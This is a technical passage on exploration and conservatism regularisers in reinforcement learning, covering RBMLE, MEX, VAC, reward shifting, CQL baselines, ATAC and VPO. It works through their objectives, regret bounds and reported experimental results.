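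Mete, Singh and Kumar, in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective, give the rule for the simplest case, a choice between actions with normally distributed rewards. It is easy to derive for unit variance and $g(x) = x$. If an action has averaged $\bar r$ over $N$ tries, the best optimistic value for it maximises $\eta q - \tfrac{1}{2}N(q - \bar r)^2$. The solution is $q = \bar r + \eta/N$, and the maximum is $\eta\,(\bar r + \eta/2N)$, so the agent should take the action with the highest

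$$\bar r + \frac{\eta}{2N}.$$

With $\eta = 10$, an action gets a bonus of 1 after 5 tries and 0.1 after 50. The bonus therefore behaves like a measure of uncertainty, although the agent never computes one.

The 1982 guarantee concerns an average over infinite time, so it is unaffected by any finite amount of wasted effort. Much later, Mete, Singh and colleagues proved that for finite problems the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proof requires a weight proportional to $a\log t$ plus a constant, where $a$ exceeds $|X|^3|U|/(2p_{\min}\Delta_{\min})$. Here $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. With 20 states, 20 actions, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.1, $a$ must exceed 80 million, so the theorem shows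 that optimism works but does not help in setting the weight.

The method has several names. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) calls it "value-biased" and credits another 1982 paper, by Kumar and Lin, which dropped the restriction to a finite set of candidate models.

### The MEX objective

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, apply the same idea to Q-functions. Their method, MEX, works in episodes of $H$ steps that all begin in a state $s_1$, with a separate Q-function $Q_h$ for each step. Before each episode it chooses

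$$Q = \arg\max_Q \Big\{ \max_a Q_1(s_1,a) - \eta_{\text{MEX}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} L_h(Q) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the value that $Q$ predicts at the start, and $L_h$ is the Bellman loss at step $h$, summed over all earlier episodes. The agent then acts on the chosen $Q$ and adds the new transitions to the loss. A version that learns transition probabilities replaces the Bellman loss with the negative log-likelihood, which makes it very close to the 1982 estimate.

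Liu and colleagues write plain $\eta$ for the weight on the loss, so in their notation a larger $\eta$ means less optimism. Here the optimism weight multiplies the promised value instead. Dividing the objective by $\eta_{\text{MEX}}$ and changing its sign gives the equivalent problem

$$\min_Q \Big\{ \sum_{h=1}^{H} L_h(Q) - \eta \max_a Q_1(s_1,a) \Big\}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\eta_{\text{MEX}}}.$$

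At $\eta = 0$ only the Bellman loss remains.

The bonus applies only to the start state, but it still leads the agent to try new actions in later states. Suppose one action at the start has led to a state $s_2$ a hundred times, and the agent has never tried one of the actions there. Raising only the value at the start by 1 adds 100 to the squared error. Raising the value of the untried action also raises the target for the value at the start, so both values can rise together without adding to the error. Maximising the objective therefore gives a $Q$ whose policy goes to $s_2$ and tries the action. The value of an untried action must be capped somehow, and the analysis does this by assuming a bounded Bellman error.

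Liu and colleagues define $L_h$ as the squared error from ordinary Q-learning minus the smallest squared error that any candidate function achieves against the same targets. If a transition leads to a value of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 1, but its mean squared error is also 1 because the outcome is random. The smallest achievable error is also 1, so the difference is 0. Without the subtraction, the loss would favour Q-functions whose targets vary less.

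### What the regret theorem guarantees

Regret adds up how far each episode's policy $\pi_k$ falls short of the optimal one over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \big).$$

An agent that never learns has regret proportional to $K$. For MEX, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{d\, \iota B K}, \qquad \iota = H \log(HK/\delta) + \log N,$$

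if $\eta_{\text{MEX}} = \sqrt{d/(\iota B K)}$. Here $N$ is the number of candidate Q-functions, $B$ is the square of the bound on the Bellman error, and $d$ is the generalised eluder coefficient. Apart from logarithms, the average shortfall per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the true optimal Q-function is among the candidates. It also assumes a form of completeness: computing Bellman targets from any candidate must give another candidate. The generalised eluder coefficient measures how often a Q-function can fit all past data and still be badly wrong about what its own policy will earn. It is small when errors on familiar data reveal errors elsewhere. Formally, write $V_k$ for the value promised in episode $k$ and $E$ for the expected squared Bellman errors of each chosen $Q$ on the data from earlier episodes, summed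 over all episodes. Then $d$ is the smallest number for which, apart from lower-order terms,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_k - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big) \le \frac{\mu}{2} E + \frac{d}{2\mu} \quad \text{for every } \mu > 0.$$

The proof splits the regret into two sums:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^*(s_1) - V_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_k - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big).$$

The true $Q^*$ was available in every episode and MEX preferred another function, so $V^* - V_k$ is at most $\eta_{\text{MEX}}$ times the amount by which the loss of $Q^*$ exceeds that of the chosen $Q$. The loss of $Q^*$ is nothing but sampling noise. The first sum is therefore at most $c\,\eta_{\text{MEX}}(\iota B K - E)$ for some constant $c$. The eluder coefficient bounds the second sum, and choosing $\mu = 2c\,\eta_{\text{MEX}}$ makes the two terms in $E$ cancel. What remains is

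$$c\,\eta_{\text{MEX}}\, \iota B K + \frac{d}{4c\,\eta_{\text{MEX}}},$$

and the stated $\eta_{\text{MEX}}$ balances the two parts.

In the convention used here, the theorem's optimism weight $\eta$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ for a summed loss, where $K$ is the number of episodes. This fits Kumar and Becker's rule that the weight should grow without limit but more slowly than time. Most code averages the loss over transitions instead, and dividing the whole objective by $K$ turns $\sqrt{K}$ into $1/\sqrt{K}$. At 10,000 episodes, this changes the factor from 100 to 0.01, so a weight copied from the theory without conversion could be 10,000 times too large.

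The theorem does not cover neural networks trained by gradient descent. It requires finding the exact maximum over all candidates before every episode, whereas gradient descent takes small steps from the current candidate. Deep Q-learning also treats the target as a constant during an update, so it misses the effect where raising the value of an untried action raises the value at the start. The proof handles a finite set of candidates. Liu and colleagues say that a standard covering argument extends it to infinite sets, but they bound the eluder coefficient only for examples with linear or similar structure. Their neural-network version also changes the objective by subtracting the average value under a uniform random policy.

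### A joint search over values and policies

MEX is also awkward to optimise because its loss contains $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ for every recorded next state, so each change to $Q$ means solving all those maximisations again. The value-biased likelihood has a similar difficulty, and Mete, Singh and Kumar, in their retrospective, call efficient computation for Markov decision processes an important open problem. In *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose the value-incentivised actor-critic (VAC) to avoid the nested maximisation in MEX.

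The optimism term comes from maximising the value at the start, subject to the Bellman equation holding exactly for every state and action. If the candidate functions include $Q^*$, it is the only one that satisfies all the constraints, so the maximisation has no effect. With limited data, only some of the constraints apply, and the maximisation selects the function with the highest value at the start among those that satisfy them.

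To soften a constraint, let $\delta$ be the average Bellman error for one state and action, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to it, and add a quadratic term with a small coefficient $\kappa$. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives

$$\min_\lambda \Big\{ \lambda\delta + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lambda^2 \Big\} = -\frac{\delta^2}{2\kappa}.$$

Each constraint has become a squared penalty, and the whole problem is the MEX objective with $\eta_{\text{MEX}} = 1/(2\kappa)$, or $\eta = 2\kappa$. Because the penalty squares the average error, $L_h$ subtracts the part of the squared error due to chance. (One intermediate identity in the paper has its sign reversed, but the final objective is correct.) Liu and colleagues stress that MEX is not the Lagrangian form of earlier methods, which search for the most optimistic function within a confidence set. This is consistent with the derivation by Yang and colleagues, which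 starts from a different constraint.

VAC then replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average under an explicit policy, and searches over both:

$$\min_{Q,\,\pi} \Big\{ L(Q,\pi) - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_1(s_1,a)] \Big\}.$$

Yang and colleagues also put the weight on the loss, and call it $\alpha$. In practice, training can alternate between fitting the critic to the data for the current policy, with a bias towards high values at the start, and improving the actor by gradient steps. Apart from the bias, this is ordinary actor-critic training, so it is far easier to add to existing code than a nested maximisation.

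For linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features ($d$ here is not the eluder coefficient), the regret over $T$ episodes is of order $dH^2\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, so the bound is off by at most $\sqrt{H}$, a factor of 10 for episodes of 100 steps. With discounting, VAC needs on the order of $d^2/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount alone contributes a factor of $10^{10}$, so the bound is not much use for planning a training run. Both results assume the exact joint optimum, not alternating updates.

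The September 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments and leaves testing to follow-up work, so VAC's advantage over MEX in practice is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A much simpler way to get either conservatism or optimism is to add a constant $b$ to every reward and leave the algorithm unchanged, as Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) do in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. As with the extra reward of $\alpha$ per step in CQL, the best policy stays the same if episodes never end.

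The shift does change learning, because a network's outputs usually start near zero. At a discount of 0.99, adding 8 to each reward raises the correct values by 800. Training raises the estimates for recorded actions towards their new values, while the estimates for unseen actions tend to stay lower, which makes the agent conservative. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward instead lowers the correct values by 50, so untried actions look better than recorded ones and the agent explores.

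Sun and colleagues tested both signs. The offline runs used only 10,000 transitions each.

| Task | Algorithm | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, offline | CQL | +1 | better than +8; larger shifts hurt |
| Walker medium, offline | CQL | +50 | better than +8 |
| Five simulated robots, online | TD3 with three Q-networks | −0.5, 0 and +0.5 | better than plain TD3 on all five |
| Mountain car and four small mazes, online | DQN | −0.5 | better than no shift |
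| Humanoid, online | TD3 | −5 | final performance 60 per cent higher |
| Humanoid, online | TD3 | +5 | slower learning and a lower final level |

TD3 is an actor-critic method and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. In the runs with three Q-networks, one network at a time guided the actor for a whole episode.

The signs match the predictions, but the results on some tasks have a second possible explanation. Hopper and Walker episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive shift also rewards staying upright, and the experiments do not separate this effect from conservatism. The Humanoid result is harder to explain this way. A shift of −5 improved performance there, even though episodes also end with a fall and a good policy earns only about 5 per step, so the shift cancels most of the reward for staying up.

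The best offline shift was 1 on one dataset and 50 on another, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory for choosing it. Online, moderate shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well in the mazes when combined with an exploration bonus, while much larger shifts made the agent explore too much for the number of steps it had. A negative shift also helps only when exploration is what limits performance. In mazes up to size 10, it did about as well as occasional random actions, and it made a difference only at sizes 15 and 20.

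The same reasoning exposed a flaw in the usual way of combining DQN with random network distillation, a popular method that adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar situations. At the start everything is unfamiliar, so every reward rises by about 1, which is a positive shift. DQN did worse with this bonus than without it, but subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive made it do better than plain DQN.

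The CQL penalty keeps pushing values in one direction throughout training, but a shift does not. In a table, the value of an unseen action stays where it was initialised. In a network, training on recorded actions can also change the values of similar unseen actions, so the pessimism or optimism can fade even if the agent has never tried those actions.

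## Choosing what to subtract: nothing, the data or a uniform random policy

Adding a constant to every reward shifts all the Q-values together. The regularisers in CQL and MEX act more selectively, and how selectively depends on what they subtract. CQL's two-term penalty subtracts the average Q-value of the recorded actions, while the one-term penalty and the MEX objective subtract nothing. The neural-network version of MEX subtracts the average Q-value under the uniform random policy, $u$. A regulariser's baseline is the policy whose average Q-value it subtracts.

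### One formula for both signs

All of these regularisers fit into one loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}[Q(s,a)] \Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

Here $p$ is the policy in the first average and $q$ is the baseline. A positive $\alpha$ lowers the values of actions that $p$ takes, which makes the loss conservative. A negative $\alpha$ raises them, and the optimism weight is $\eta = -\alpha$. If $q$ is zero, nothing is subtracted.

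With a table of Q-values, the minimum follows in the same way as for CQL. In each state, the slope $\alpha(p(a) - q(a)) + \beta(a)(Q(a) - T(a))$ must be zero, so

$$Q(a) = T(a) - \alpha\, \frac{p(a) - q(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ has the same effect as changing the sign of $\alpha$, so the same regulariser can be called optimistic or conservative. For example, an optimistic regulariser that favours the policy's actions and subtracts the uniform average is identical to a conservative one that penalises uniformly random actions and subtracts the policy's average.

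### Why a constant cancels

Suppose every Q-value in a state rises by $c$. The regulariser becomes

$$\alpha \sum_a (p(a) - q(a))(Q(a) + c) = \alpha \sum_a (p(a) - q(a))\,Q(a),$$

because $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1. With any baseline, the term depends only on differences between actions. Without one, it changes by $\alpha c$, so the loss can also fall by moving all the values together.

The same cancellation appears in the solution. Weighted by the data, the average change in $Q$ is

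$$\sum_a \beta(a) \cdot \Big(-\alpha\, \frac{p(a) - q(a)}{\beta(a)}\Big) = -\alpha \sum_a (p(a) - q(a)) = 0.$$

Without a baseline, the average change is $-\alpha$ per update, so an optimistic agent with $\eta = 0.01$ gains 0.01 on the average recorded action at every step. If episodes never end and the discount is 0.99, this drift adds 1 to every Q-value without indicating which actions are worth trying.

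Any baseline removes the average drift, but baselines can differ in how they distribute the correction across actions. In the conservative case, the data baseline adds $\alpha$ back to every action, whereas the uniform baseline adds back $\alpha u(a)/\beta(a)$, which is largest for the rarest actions, the ones whose values a conservative method should lower most. In the optimistic case the signs reverse, so the uniform baseline subtracts the most from the rarest actions.

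### How a uniform baseline loses the lower bound

Take a state with two actions, where the data contains the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, so $\beta = (0.1, 0.9)$. The current policy is $\pi = (0.4, 0.6)$ and the penalty applies to that policy, so $p = \pi$. The three choices change the values as follows:

| Baseline | First action | Second action | Policy's average value |
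|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4.00α | −0.67α | −2.00α |
| the data, β | −3.00α | +0.33α | −1.00α |
| uniform, u | +1.00α | −0.11α | +0.33α |

With no baseline or with the data as the baseline, the second action's value rises by 3.33α relative to the first's. With the uniform baseline, it falls by 1.11α. The policy takes the first action four times as often as it appears in the data. The penalty is meant to discourage this, but with the uniform baseline it raises that action's value, because the policy takes the action with probability 0.4 and the uniform policy takes it with probability 0.5.

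A little algebra shows when this happens. With $D(\pi) = \sum_a (\pi - \beta)^2/\beta$, the chi-squared divergence from the CQL bound, the change in the policy's value is

$$-\alpha \Big[ D(\pi) - \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a) - \beta(a))(q(a) - \beta(a))}{\beta(a)} \Big].$$

If the baseline is the data, the second sum is zero and the value cannot rise. If the baseline differs from the data in the same direction as the policy, the second sum is positive and can exceed $D(\pi)$. With two actions and a uniform baseline, the value rises exactly when the policy lies between the data and the uniform policy. An actor that starts nearly random and moves towards the recorded actions passes through this range, and a bonus for randomness can keep it there.

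In an appendix to the CQL paper, Kumar and colleagues ask which baselines guarantee a lower bound for every policy. They fix $q$ and look for the policy that makes the penalty on its own value as small as possible. The answer is the even mixture $\pi^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta$. Substituting it back gives

$$\sum_a \pi^*(a)\, \frac{\pi^*(a) - q(a)}{\beta(a)} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(1 - \sum_a \frac{q(a)^2}{\beta(a)}\Big) = -\frac{D(q)}{4},$$

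which is negative unless $q = \beta$. Their Theorem D.3 concludes that, among baselines, only the data guarantees the bound. In the two-action example the worst policy is $(0.3, 0.7)$, and its value rises by 0.44α. In a state with ten actions, one with 91 per cent of the data and nine with 1 per cent each, the rise can reach 2.0α per update. If every state looked like this, it would compound to 200α at a discount of 0.99, and a larger penalty weight would only make it worse.

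The theorem is about the worst case, so a uniform baseline still works for some policies. In the two-action example, the policy $(0.9, 0.1)$ takes the rare action more often than a uniform random policy would, and the uniform baseline lowers its value by 3.56α, compared with 7.11α for the data baseline. A uniform baseline can therefore correct the value of a policy that takes a rare action very often, but fail to correct one that takes it only slightly more often than it appears in the data.

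The two baselines are the same when a uniformly random policy collected the data. The bound then holds, but the penalty is of little use because the data also covers every action well. D4RL's random datasets come close to this case.

CQL's ablations on Hopper compare the data baseline with no baseline. Without the data baseline, the return of the log-sum-exp version fell from 1,866 to 1,028 on the medium dataset and from 1,563 to 865 on medium-replay. On medium-expert it barely changed, at 3,610 against 3,628. One possible explanation is that the data baseline adds a reward of $\alpha$ per step, which favours staying upright on Hopper. The paper does not test a uniform baseline.

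### Where the baseline pulls the policy

In tabular Q-learning, only the regulariser changes the value of an action with no data. The conservative penalty pushes that value down with force $\alpha\pi(a)$ if the baseline is nothing or the data. With the uniform baseline, the force is $\alpha(\pi(a) - u(a))$, which pushes the value up whenever the policy takes the action less often than the uniform policy would. Only the policy's response limits this rise. As the value increases, the policy takes the action more often, until its probability exceeds $u(a)$ and the regulariser starts pushing the value down.

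The penalty therefore stops lowering the value of an unseen action when the policy takes that action as often as a uniform random policy would. If the data contains only one of ten actions, a policy that takes each of the others at that rate chooses an action outside the data 90% of the time. An actor that always takes the single best action cannot settle at that rate and may keep switching between actions, because the penalty lowers the value of whichever action it has just chosen and raises the values of the rest.

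The log-sum-exp version makes the pull explicit. If $\mu^*$ is the softmax of the Q-values, then

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(a)} - \sum_a q(a) Q(a) = -\sum_a q(a) \ln \mu^*(a).$$

The right-hand side is the behavioural cloning loss for actions drawn from $q$, so a conservative regulariser trains the policy to imitate its baseline. In CQL(H) the baseline is the data, while a uniform baseline pushes the policy towards choosing actions at random. An optimistic regulariser has the opposite sign and pushes the policy away from $q$. It favours actions that are rare in the data if the data term is subtracted, or a policy that concentrates on a few actions if the uniform average is subtracted.

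### Optimism with the same three baselines

Now let the policy always take the first action, so $p = (1, 0)$, with the same data $\beta = (0.1, 0.9)$ and $\eta = 0.01$:

| Baseline | First action | Second action | First action if it returns to the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +0.100 | 0 | +10 |
| the data, β | +0.090 | −0.010 | +9 |
| uniform, u | +0.050 | −0.006 | +5 |

The last column assumes that the first action leads back to the same state. Each update's target then includes the lift from earlier updates, so at a discount of 0.99 the lift accumulates to 100 times that of a single update. A seemingly negligible optimism weight can therefore change the values substantially. Subtracting the uniform baseline halves this effect.

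The lift is halved only because there are two actions. For a policy that always takes one action, the uniform baseline reduces the lift by the fraction $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With ten actions the reduction is 10 per cent, so a compounded lift of 10 becomes 9. With continuous actions and a deterministic actor, a random action almost never matches the actor's choice, and the reduction disappears. Subtracting the uniform average therefore does little to limit the value of the preferred action.

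The remaining effects are the removal of the common drift and a pressure on the gap between the preferred action and the average one. In the earlier example, one action has 91 per cent of the data and nine have 1 per cent each. If the policy prefers the common action, then without a baseline $\eta = 0.01$ raises that action's value by 0.011 and leaves the others unchanged. With the uniform baseline, its value rises by 0.010 and each rare action's value falls by 0.10, so the gap is ten times as wide. The data baseline lowers all ten values by 0.01 relative to no baseline, so the gap stays at 0.011. The uniform baseline widens the gap here because the preferred action is already common. In the two-action example above, where the preferred action is rare, it narrows the gap from 0.10 to 0.056.

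### Whether the agent still tries new actions

Widening the gap in favour of a familiar action discourages exploration, and the harm can be large. In the earlier example of the agent that gives up too soon, the estimates are 0.5 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, which is actually better. Suppose the agent has tried them 96 and 4 times, and the loss uses the summed squared error with a factor of ½ and an optimism weight of 10.

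The exact MEX objective is optimised over all Q-functions, including those that raise either action's value. Raising the second action to $0.3 + 10/4 = 2.8$ gives a better objective than raising the first to $0.5 + 10/96 = 0.60$, so the agent tries the second action and discovers that its estimate was wrong. An actor-critic version starts from the current policy, which prefers the first action, and raises only that action's value. The second stays at 0.3, and the agent does not try it. With the uniform baseline, the first action goes to 0.55 and the second drops to $0.3 - 5/4 = -0.95$. The agent fails to try the second action mainly because the current policy replaces the joint search, but the baseline also lowers that action's value further.

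The regulariser still supports exploration in one situation, when the policy has just switched to an action that is rare in the data. In the two-action example, the lift is 0.05 while the preferred action makes up a tenth of the data and 0.01 once it makes up half. The agent therefore tends to keep taking a new action long enough to learn about it, but something else, such as random noise in the actions, has to make it try that action first.

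With the data as the baseline, this lift shrinks to zero as the preferred action comes to make up all the data. With the uniform baseline, a lift of 0.005 remains even when the agent has taken no other action. That could help stability, since the regulariser does not vanish when the stored actions resemble the policy's own, as they often do online. However, the lift is a bonus for strongly favouring one action and is unrelated to uncertainty.

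### What the MEX implementation subtracts

For their model-free experiments, Liu and colleagues print the following objective, here with the symbols used above:

$$\min_Q \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}[Q(s,a)]\Big].$$

The baseline is the uniform random policy. The stated reason is that the plain optimism term involves only the current policy's value, so "the policy may be ever-changing" and training may become unstable. The squared error has no factor of ½, so the same $\eta$ produces half the shift given by the common formula. As written, the maximisation over $\pi$ would select the policy with the lowest Q-values in the bonus, because the bonus has a minus sign in front. This looks like a mistake, since the method builds on TD3, whose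 actor maximises Q-values.

They describe the subtraction as similar to the treatment in CQL. Both methods subtract a second average, but CQL takes that average over the data. The CQL paper uses the uniform policy in the other term of the difference, as the reference distribution that leads to the log-sum-exp penalty and as a source of sampled actions for computing it. A further variant, which penalises the variance of Q-values across actions, can use the uniform policy to choose the actions whose values go down.

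With the minus sign moved inside the brackets, the optimistic regulariser becomes $\eta(\mathbb{E}_u[Q] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q])$, which lowers the values of random actions and raises those of the policy's actions. This is a two-term CQL penalty on the uniform policy, except that it raises the values of the actor's actions instead of those in the data. The two regularisers are therefore nearly the same when an online agent's stored actions resemble those of its current actor, although one is called optimistic and the other conservative.

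Liu and colleagues also give a softer variant, which replaces the uniform average with $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Its regulariser is

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big],$$

exactly the CQL(H) penalty with the actor in place of the data. It pushes each value up with force $\eta(\pi(a) - \mu^*(a))$. If the actor already matches the softmax of the Q-values, the force is zero for every action and no optimism remains. If the Q-values are $(1, 0)$ and the actor always takes the first action, the force on that action is 0.27η, compared with 0.5η for the uniform baseline.

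Unlike the theory, the implementation also applies the bonus to all recorded states instead of the start state, replaces the maximum with the current actor's choice, and drops the correction that subtracts the smallest achievable squared error. Spreading the bonus over all states may compensate for treating the targets as constants, but every state along a trajectory then adds its own lift.

### What the MuJoCo results can settle

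The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, to compare MEX with TD3 on standard locomotion tasks and on sparse-reward tasks, where the agent receives a reward only when it reaches a target velocity or position. For the model-free runs, Liu and colleagues set the target velocity to 3 for the hopper, walker and cheetah robots and gave the ant robot a goal at the point (2, 0). They kept TD3's other settings, including a discount of 0.99 and batches of 256 transitions, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They set the optimism weight to 0.001 for the sparse tasks and 0.0005 for the standard ones, reasoning that dense rewards call for less exploration.

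TD3 failed on many of the sparse tasks, and MEX did much better. On the standard tasks, MEX learned faster and reached higher returns. The paper reports these returns only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

The weights are small but may not be negligible. In the two-action example with the uniform baseline, a weight of 0.001 and a squared error without the factor of ½ would raise the preferred action's value by 0.0025 per update, or by 0.25 after compounding. Whether this matters depends on the scale of the rewards and on how a network spreads the change across similar actions.

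None of the reported runs isolates the effect of the baseline, so the gain over TD3 could come from optimism, from lower values for random actions, or from a wider gap between the actor's choice and the alternatives. An informative ablation would keep the optimism term and compare subtracting nothing, the data average and the uniform average, with the weight tuned separately for each. In their paper on VAC, Yang and colleagues object that the implementation makes "nontrivial modifications" to MEX, so its results do not show how much the framework itself contributes. The objection is fair, and the algebra above strengthens it by showing that the modified regulariser can act as a conservative one.

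The model-based experiments give cleaner evidence for optimism because they use the log-likelihood version of MEX, which doesn't subtract a uniform average. Liu and colleagues state that this version differs from MBPO, the comparison method, only in the value gradient used to update the model. It beat MBPO on the sparse tasks, with an optimism weight of 0.0001 for the two hopper tasks and 0.001 for the others. So optimism can help without a uniform baseline, at least when the model must fit observed rewards and transitions.

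### Subtracting the data to measure improvement

The data baseline has a justification that does not depend on tables. For any policy $\pi$, the performance difference lemma states that

$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \beta}\big[\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a')] - Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where the states follow the discounted visits of $\beta$. With the true Q-values, the two-term difference is therefore the policy's improvement over the data, apart from the factor $1-\gamma$. The uniform version has no such meaning on ordinary data. To measure improvement over a random policy, the states would also have to come from a random policy.

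Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an offline algorithm, ATAC, on this difference. Write $L(\pi, Q)$ for the two-term difference with the data as the baseline and $E(\pi, Q)$ for the mean squared Bellman error. The critic looks for the Q-function that makes the policy look worst relative to the data while still fitting the transitions:

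$$Q_\pi = \arg\min_Q \big\{ L(\pi, Q) + w E(\pi, Q) \big\}.$$

The actor then chooses the policy that maximises $L(\pi, Q_\pi)$. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism. Their weight $w$ multiplies the Bellman error, so a larger $w$ means less pessimism. This weight corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(2w)$ in the common formula.

The proof that this cannot do worse than the data is short. The true $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, and the critic minimises the whole expression, so

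$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi) - J(\beta)\big) = L(\pi, Q^\pi) \ge L(\pi, Q_\pi) + w E(\pi, Q_\pi) \ge L(\pi, Q_\pi).$$

The actor thus maximises a lower bound on its improvement. If it copies the data, the difference $L(\beta, Q)$ is zero for every $Q$, so the best policy has a bound of at least zero. This holds for every $w \ge 0$. The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent $Q^\pi$ and an actor that can represent the behaviour policy. For a dataset of $N$ transitions, Cheng and colleagues prove a version with error terms that shrink as $N$ grows, as long as $w$ grows more slowly than $N$.

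Both steps work only if the data is the baseline. If the uniform policy is subtracted instead, the difference no longer equals the improvement over the data, and copying the data no longer guarantees a value of zero. If nothing is subtracted, the critic gives a lower bound on $J(\pi)$ itself, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. That bound may be much looser for some policies than for others, so the actor can end up with a policy that is worse than the data but has a tighter bound.

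Experiments on Hopper agree with the prediction about weights. In the clearest case, ATAC outperformed the behaviour policy for $w$ from 0.01 to 10 ($\alpha$ from 50 to 0.05), whereas absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. The results cover ten seeds and use the best of nine saved policies from each run.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a variant, ATAC₀, that subtracts nothing. Averaging their scores for the final policies by type of dataset gives the following picture:

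| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC, data subtracted | ATAC₀, nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, random | 0.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Three robots, medium | 48.9 | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Three robots, medium-replay | 18.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Three robots, medium-expert | 70.5 | 107.0 | 63.7 |
| Robot hand, expert | 101.0 | 115.5 | 79.9 |
| Robot hand, human | 87.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Robot hand, cloned | 39.2 | 12.2 | 17.3 |

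The subtraction made the largest difference when the data contained expert behaviour. On medium-expert and expert data, ATAC₀ scored below the policy that collected the data, while ATAC scored above it. On the other datasets for the three robots, the two methods scored similarly. The baseline is not the only difference between them, because ATAC₀ also evaluates the policy at the start state instead of at all recorded states. Each method's weight was tuned separately for each dataset by running policies in the simulator, so the scores show what each method can achieve with good tuning.

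Neither method came near the behaviour policy's performance on the human and cloned data, even with a well-chosen weight. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent the policy behind those datasets, which would break an assumption of the proof. The data baseline is a safe fallback only if the actor can reproduce the data.

### When some baseline is compulsory

In Q-learning, rewards limit how far all the values can drift together, but models trained on human preferences have no such limit. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Adding a positive constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore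 raises the predicted value without changing the fit. An optimism term with nothing subtracted could increase indefinitely in this way without worsening the fit.

Their method, VPO, removes this freedom with a calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, under which the average score must be zero. This has the same effect as subtracting the average under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, so the calibration policy is a baseline. The promised value is the best achievable score minus $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the optimal policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r(x,y) - \tau \log(\pi_r(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Its average under $\pi_r$ therefore equals its average under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, where the scores cancel, and the promised value is

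$$J^*(r) = -\tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi_r(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Raising this value online makes the calibration policy's answers less likely, and lowering it offline makes them more likely. As in the log-sum-exp identity above, optimism moves the policy away from the baseline and pessimism moves it closer.

For offline training, Cen and colleagues suggest two choices of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference model, the regulariser keeps the policy close to that model. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, the regulariser raises their probability. This is similar to DPOP, an existing method meant to stop training from making good answers less likely. A uniform calibration policy would pull an offline language model towards random text.

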